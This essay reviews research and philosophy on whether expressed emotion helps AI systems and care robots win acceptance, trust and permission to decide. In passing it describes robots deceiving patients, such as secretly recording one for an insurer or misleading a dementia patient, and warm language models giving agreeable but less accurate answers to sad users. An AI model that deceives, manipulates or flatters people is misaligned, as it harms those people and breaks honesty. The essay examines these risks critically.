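| Human writers | Labels | AI's lead in compassion (points) | How often people preferred the AI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | No | 0.65 | 68% |
| | Yes | 0.27 | 57% |
| Helpline volunteers | No | 0.83 | 74% |
| | Yes | 0.38 | 62% |

The labels removed more than half of the AI's lead in compassion, but people still preferred its replies. In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw the labels, people also found the AI's replies more understanding, validating and caring than the volunteers'. The difference was largest for caring (3.24 for the AI and 2.69 for the volunteers), the quality one might least expect people to see in a machine.

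"More compassionate than experts" is still too strong a conclusion. The volunteers had trained to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions, wait and adjust their tone, but here they had to write a single message about someone else's experience. The participants were also onlookers, and a reply that looks kind to them may not help the person who needs comfort. The replies could also be too agreeable. Validation made a reply score well here, but it was also part of the warm style that made Ibrahim and colleagues' models less accurate.

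### The same words under a different name

In these experiments, the human and AI replies differed in content as well as in label. A cleaner test changes only the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which an AI wrote all the replies and the researchers randomly labelled them as human or AI. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human. The more people suspected that an AI had edited a reply labelled as human, the less empathetic they found it.

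People respond to how caring a reply sounds, but they also seem to value the thought that someone cared enough to write it, which better wording can't supply. The loss from labeling a reply as AI-written isn't always large enough to cancel the AI's advantage. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people received replies about their own situations. When the replies were accurately labeled, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

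Wenger and colleagues tested whether people would choose to hear from a human or an AI. In their first experiment, 152 people imagined 20 distressing situations, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", then read a reply that had really come from that source.

Participants chose the human deck 57.1% of the time, but rated the AI's replies about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale that covered empathy, comfort and feeling cared for. They also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort. Two further experiments, with 196 and 195 students, showed the same pattern, and participants chose the human deck 57.8% and 62.1% of the time.

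Some of the AI's lead probably arose because the people writing replies were tired. In the first experiment, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each. The third experiment used better human replies, collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and the AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points. That experiment also included happy situations, so the better replies may not be the only reason the lead shrank.

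The preference for humans was modest too. In the first experiment, a quarter of participants chose the AI more often than not, but on average people kept going back to the human deck. They did so even though they rated the human replies lower, so a prediction based only on the ratings would have been wrong. Perhaps they wanted sympathy from someone who could mean it, or chose out of habit.

Meincke and colleagues saw a similar split with ethical advice, where people also thought less of the AI as a source than of what it wrote.

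### Liking, trust and permission to decide

Expressed emotion mainly makes people like a machine more. People tend to prefer sympathetic replies, even when they know that a machine wrote them. The same may be true of robots at work, since *Why people judge humans differently from machines* cites research whose title reports that people prefer and forgive service robots with perceived feelings. A creepy appearance can probably spoil the effect, so a designer may do better with a warm voice and a plainly mechanical body than with a nearly human face.

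The evidence on trust is more mixed. The same paper cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, but such features can suggest competence as well as feeling. Liew and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a robot's moral decisions more if they saw it as autonomous and capable of independent thought. They also report that people's willingness to follow an AI's advice on difficult healthcare decisions depends partly on how likeable it is. Warmth may therefore lead people to rely more on a machine without giving them a better reason to do so.

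The direct evidence on *permission to decide* is one experiment with HealthComp, which found no reliable gain. The empathy studies can't answer this question because none of them measured whether people thought the AI should decide anything. A patient might find a nurse far more comforting than a surgeon and still want the surgeon to decide about the operation.

Feeling does seem to affect permission when people believe it is real. It helped Colonel Jones, but people already accept that a colonel can feel. They needed persuading that HealthComp, a computer, could feel, and even after it said so in an expressive voice, its average score for experience stayed below 2 out of 5. A more convincing machine might have gained more permission, or it might have unsettled people more.

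A language model that people had talked to for weeks would be a better test than a short recording. Researchers could give one group a warm version and another a neutral version that makes the same decisions, then ask everyone whether they like the model, trust it and think it should be allowed to decide. A third group should get a neutral version that explains its reasons, because Delphi's lack of reasons counted against it.

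Until someone runs a test like that, a hospital should be careful about what it concludes from patient satisfaction. Patients could rate an expressive care robot highly because they enjoy talking to it, and still object when it decides whether to accept their refusal of an antibiotic.

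## Is it right to win acceptance by making a machine appear to feel?

Suppose patients accept a care robot because it looks concerned and speaks gently, although it feels nothing. Many people would say that its makers had tricked the patients. Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who worried about "psychopathic" robots, is less troubled by this, because he thinks people also accept one another by appearances.

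### The argument from appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. On the usual view, a moral agent has to choose freely and know right from wrong, and both of these require consciousness.
2. Nobody can observe another person's consciousness or free will. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds.
3. In practice, this doesn't stop us. We hold people responsible because of how they look, speak and behave.
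4. So our practice of holding one another responsible depends on appearances, and it works well enough.
5. If a machine one day appears to us as other people do, we will be justified in treating it in a similar way, to the extent that it appears similar.

Coeckelbergh supports the third step with the example of a criminal trial. A court can't look inside the defendant's head to check for free will, so it reconstructs the crime, imagines what the defendant and the victim were thinking, and judges how the defendant comes across. Some of these reconstructions are better than others, so Coeckelbergh doesn't think all impressions are equally good.

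He calls the result *virtual* moral agency and responsibility, which carries only virtual blame. We might scold a robot and it might look unhappy, but it wouldn't have to suffer. In 2009 he thought that no existing robot struck most people as a moral agent, so the blame for any harm belonged with users and designers. He later extended the argument to emotions, and suggested that engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots that learn to appear to have them.

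None of this implies that such a robot would feel anything. The argument's force comes from consistency, since people who want proof that a robot's concern is real accept a nurse's concern without such proof.

### Why a nurse's face is better evidence

We can't prove that the nurse is concerned, but we have good reasons to think so. She has a body and brain much like ours, and she grew up being hurt and comforted as we did. When we look the way she looks now, we are usually concerned, and the simplest explanation is that she is too. A robot shares none of this biology or history, so the same expression on its face could easily have a different cause. A dog does share some of our biology, so its yelp is better evidence of pain than a robot's complaint in perfect English.

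Coeckelbergh could reply that people attributed feelings to one another long before they knew anything about brains. But even then, they knew that other people are born, grow up and bleed.

A designer also chooses the robot's expression. Coeckelbergh himself points out that we make artificial actors and can give them "the appearance we want". This weakens his argument, because a designer may have chosen the concerned face after finding that patients cooperate with it. The robot would then look concerned whether or not it felt anything, so we could learn nothing about its feelings from its face. People fake expressions too, but we allow for this when we have reason to suspect it, which is why most of us read less into a salesman's smile than into a friend's.

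Designers can make a machine appear to feel without much effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One explanation is that our ancestors did better to see too many minds than too few, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal. This habit also makes people easy to mislead with a machine.

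Suppose the defendant in the trial example weeps with remorse, and the police then find messages in which he discusses practising his tears. The jury should take his remorse less seriously. Coeckelbergh could say that the messages are just more appearances, but then "appearance" includes everything we can find out, including how engineers built the robot. If the robot's sad face runs on a timer, it will not appear sad to anyone who knows about the timer.

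Coeckelbergh is right that we can't demand certainty about anyone's feelings. But we can still ask for evidence, and an expression designed to win our trust is poor evidence of feeling.

### Is it deception?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that simulated thinking may count as thinking but simulated feeling is never feeling. She worries that people will settle for the company of machines that cannot care about them.

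In 2006, Robert and Linda Sparrow made a similar objection to robots in aged care. They argued that people who feel loved or cared for by a robot usually feel that way because they believe it has properties it lacks, so their comfort depends on a delusion. They also think we have a duty to see the world as it is, and that failing to do so is a minor moral failure.

Coeckelbergh answers them in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, where he divides the objection into three complaints.

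Some object that emotional robots intend to deceive. Coeckelbergh replies that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually just want people to find them natural to deal with. Even deliberate illusion can be harmless, as when children watch a film about talking bears. But *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) argues that deception doesn't require intention, and is wrong in social robots when it harms individuals or society. If a family left their father alone with a robot because they thought it understood him, he could come to harm even if its designers meant well.

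Another complaint is that the machine's emotions are not real. Coeckelbergh grants that they are artificial, but doubts that this matters if people enjoy the interaction, since we also respond to characters in films and games. He also doubts we can assume that human emotions express a true inner self, an idea he traces largely to the Romantics. However, a patient may rely on a robot in ways that nobody relies on a film character, such as to notice that he has stopped eating. If he thinks the robot worries about him, he may expect it to do what a worried person would do, such as check on him at night. If it won't, he has a practical reason to care whether its worry is real.

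The remaining complaint is that the robot pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't. Coeckelbergh responds by drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. The robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call only the first appearance real. He also thinks philosophers risk being paternalistic when they tell happy users that their experience is an illusion.

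The charge of paternalism has some force against anyone who would take the robot away, but much less against someone who only wants the user to know how it works. The view from the laboratory is also better for predicting what the robot will do when its software fails or the company stops supporting it.

Coeckelbergh, a leading defender of emotional appearances in robots, suggests that we may eventually stop asking whether a robot's emotional responses are authentic and ask instead whether they are appropriate to the situation. He admits he doesn't know whether this would be a change for the better. For now, he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that strike people as deceptive. So he thinks emotional appearances could reduce the trust they are meant to win.

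### Does it help if everyone knows?

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think a machine that pretends to have emotions can be as innocent of deception as an actor who weeps on stage, provided that people know at some level that it is pretending. They make an exception for young children, who may not be able to tell pretended emotions from real ones. Similarly, Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares machines that create illusions to stage magic.

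Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, separates three forms of robotic deception that are easy to run together:

| Form | What the robot does | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misrepresents the world outside it | It tells a patient that his daughter has phoned when she hasn't |
| Superficial state deception | Seems to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks | It looks sad when he is in pain |
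| Hidden state deception | Conceals a capacity or inner state that it has | It turns its head away but keeps recording him |

Danaher worries most about the hidden kind of deception, which he describes as a form of betrayal. He thinks a robot that merely seems to have feelings is usually not a serious problem, because he holds that how a robot behaves should settle how we treat it. This view faces much the same difficulties as Coeckelbergh's.

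The distinction is useful, but a robot can combine the two kinds. A sad face could keep the patient talking while the robot recorded him for an insurance company. Andres Rosero led an experiment on how people judge robots that lie in medical, cleaning and retail jobs. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), he says he wanted to study cases like this, where human-like design could be used to manipulate people.

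In his part of Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas defends pretended feeling on different grounds. He argues that a care robot that mimics human feelings deceives no one if it genuinely follows ethical principles, unlike a person who fakes friendliness to hide harmful intentions. If the robot says "I'm worried about you", the patient may mistakenly think that it feels worried, but he would be right to think that he is in danger and that the robot will get help.

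An article co-written by the philosopher Paul Dumouchel goes further and rejects the charge that emotional robots are "cheating". It argues that robots can coordinate emotionally with people, and that this matters instead of whether they can have emotions. The argument applies to a robot that helps an agitated patient calm down by slowing its movements, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may let him believe that the robot loves him.

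Rosas's defence seems to require only good conduct, while Formosa and Ryan's requires people to know that the robot is pretending. That knowledge may not be enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as though it had a human-like mind. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot whose users read understanding into its very simple replies. Unlike a theatre audience, which goes home after the play, a lonely patient may talk to the robot every day for years.

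The review sorts 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like into five groups: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. The care robot could raise all five. A patient might overestimate what it knows, become attached to it, or leave too many decisions to it. He might blame the robot for a mistake that its makers should answer for, and the hospital might use his attachment as an excuse to employ fewer nurses. A label saying "this robot has no feelings" mainly addresses the first concern, that he will overestimate what it knows. The reviewers therefore discuss education and governance as well as changes in how companies design and describe their systems.

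The risk of misplaced blame matters especially when a machine makes moral decisions. People who delegate a moral choice to an AI already tend to feel less responsible for it, and a robot that looks sorry could make it easier for others to see them as less responsible too.

### Concern for the machine's own treatment

People may also start to worry about the robot's welfare. Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm various artificial beings. Each participant considered 26 descriptions, which varied at random on 11 features, such as how autonomous the machine was, what kind of body it had, and whether it tried to avoid damage. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could separate, for example, the effect of a human-like body from that of the emotions people might expect with it.

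All 11 features made some difference. The capacity to express emotion and the capacity for moral judgment mattered most, followed by recognising emotions, cooperating with people and having a human-like body.

In this experiment, machines that made moral judgments seemed more in need of protection. This is a little surprising because, according to one psychological theory, people tend to see others either as doers of good and harm or as victims and beneficiaries, so a machine that judges might seem to need less protection. Ladak and colleagues conclude that the more human-like machines seem in mind, body and behaviour, the more moral consideration people give them.

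An engineer who follows the argument from social acceptance would add the same two features, expressed emotion and moral judgment, to win acceptance. People might then be more reluctant to switch the robot off. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people hesitated more before turning off an agreeable robot. On a ward, a nurse might put off restarting a faulty machine because it looked frightened. Ladak and colleagues' own experiment used descriptions, though, so it doesn't show how strongly people would react to a real robot. It also can't establish whether harming one would be wrong.

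Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks developers should avoid this situation altogether. In an August 2025 essay, he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. His main fear was that people would believe the illusion so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to build AI that doesn't claim to have feelings or to suffer.

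Others are less sure that there is nothing to protect. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) calls for "less certainty and more caution and patience" in thinking about robots' moral standing. Anthropic took a small precaution of this kind in 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, in case the models' welfare matters.

If Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, a machine that had learned never to express distress, as he proposes, couldn't tell anyone that it was suffering. Designing a robot's expressions to win acceptance also gives people worse evidence about how to treat it. A frightened face may lead the nurse to put protecting the robot ahead of a patient's needs, even though the robot feels nothing. And if the robot does have feelings, a face designed to please patients may hide them.

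### Why build a moral machine at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that the burden of proof lies with the people who want to build these machines. They accept that robots will work in hospitals and other places where moral questions arise, but point out that heart monitors do too, and nobody thinks a heart monitor needs ethics. They also mention Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. It helps in matters of life and death, but a human operator still makes the decision.

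They think that most of what machine ethicists want is safety, which engineers already know how to improve, as with sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. Calling a robot "moral" rather than safe invites people to believe that it cares about them. This might increase sales, but it creates a one-sided relationship based on a fiction. They therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues.

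The philosopher Erica Neely doubts that the word "moral" has this effect. In her section of Poulsen and colleagues' paper, she notes that Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics don't specifically require the ability to feel, so a moral machine needn't claim to care. This is a good defence of a robot that follows principles without pretending to have emotions, but not of a designer who adds a caring manner to win acceptance, since that designer is inviting people to believe that the robot cares.

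Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need ethics, but reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to rescue you if you fall in. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. A robot designed only for safety would try to make all patients take their medicine, even when they have the right to refuse. Such cases require a moral judgment, and a human may be too slow or unavailable to make it.

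They also question the suggestion that we could restrict complex machines to settings where they can do no harm. That works for a program that plays the board game Go, but a self-driving car confined to roads without pedestrians or human drivers would be much less useful and might save fewer lives.

Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument here, at least for machines that must act without waiting for a person. In the case of the refused antibiotic, for example, neither giving the drug nor withholding it is simply the safe choice. However, their examples support machines that make moral judgments, not machines that appear to have feelings. They doubt that good decisions require emotions, and think functional emotions could provide any benefits that emotions bring.

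Few other writers have taken their side so openly. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and classed theirs as the only one that openly favoured developing such machines. Two were clearly against and seven were neutral. A single reviewer chose this small sample, so it isn't a reliable survey of opinion in the field.

### Is public trust a good reason?

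Some machine ethicists argue that moral abilities would make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people can accept things that are not acceptable, such as phones that track their location. They also ask *what* the public is supposed to trust. A friendly face does not show people how an algorithm works, which they need to see in order to trust it. Nor does it provide the code of conduct needed to trust the designers, or the standards and certification, like those for Fairtrade goods, needed to trust the development process.

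They doubt that "trust" is even the right word. We feel betrayed when a person we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when a machine does, so perhaps we merely rely on machines. Formosa and Ryan answer that people do blame robots, and so can presumably feel let down by them. This also suggests a danger in emotional design, because a patient who thought the robot was his friend has more reason to feel betrayed.

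Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on *predictability*, as when I trust my car to start, from trust based on understanding *why* someone acts. Moral abilities could increase the second kind of trust but reduce the first. An ordinary bomb explodes when dropped, but one with ethical constraints might not if it detects a child. A care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good, and so become less trustworthy. They conclude that trust is not a reason for or against moral machines in general, so the most prominent defence of these machines doesn't depend on people accepting them.

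Poulsen and colleagues disagree about how to earn trust. Adam Poulsen wants robots to be sociable as well as demonstrably ethical, as long as their sociability doesn't misrepresent their ethics. The Andersons rely on consistency and on principles that anyone can inspect. Neely observes that we trust people because of how they usually act, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Her standard seems the most useful here because it ties trust to conduct.

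### Making trust match reliability

Acceptance is worth increasing when people trust a machine less than it deserves. For example, 28% of participants still chose the doctor when HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. If 100 real patients chose the same way, about seven of the 28 decisions left to the doctor would turn out badly, compared with one or two if HealthComp made them.

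Reiter and colleagues list a perceived lack of empathy among the reasons the public resists moral machines, along with worries about fairness and extreme expectations of performance. If the perceived lack of empathy is what puts these 28 people off, a kinder manner might lead some of them to a better decision. This is the best case for using emotional design to win acceptance, but it depends entirely on HealthComp being right 95% of the time. The same manner would presumably also attract patients to a version that was right only half the time.

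People can easily trust the warm language models too much. These models made more errors than the originals, especially when users were sad, so making a model warmer can make it more attractive but less reliable. A grieving person who asked such a model about a medicine might feel less need to double-check its answer, even though they would have more reason to. Its developers should make it more accurate or encourage people to rely on it less, even if this makes it less popular.

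So acceptance is a poor design goal by itself. A designer can test a feature by asking whether it would also make a bad machine more acceptable. A permanently concerned face would, but publishing an honest record of the machine's decisions would not, since a bad record should put people off.

A machine's expressed emotion can be acceptable if it depends on something that matters. If a care robot sounded worried only when a patient's breathing got worse, nurses could check on the patient and learn over a few weeks how often the worried tone was justified. But if the hospital also made the robot sound worried whenever a patient refused a pill, the nurses would have to guess whether the patient was in danger or had only refused a pill.
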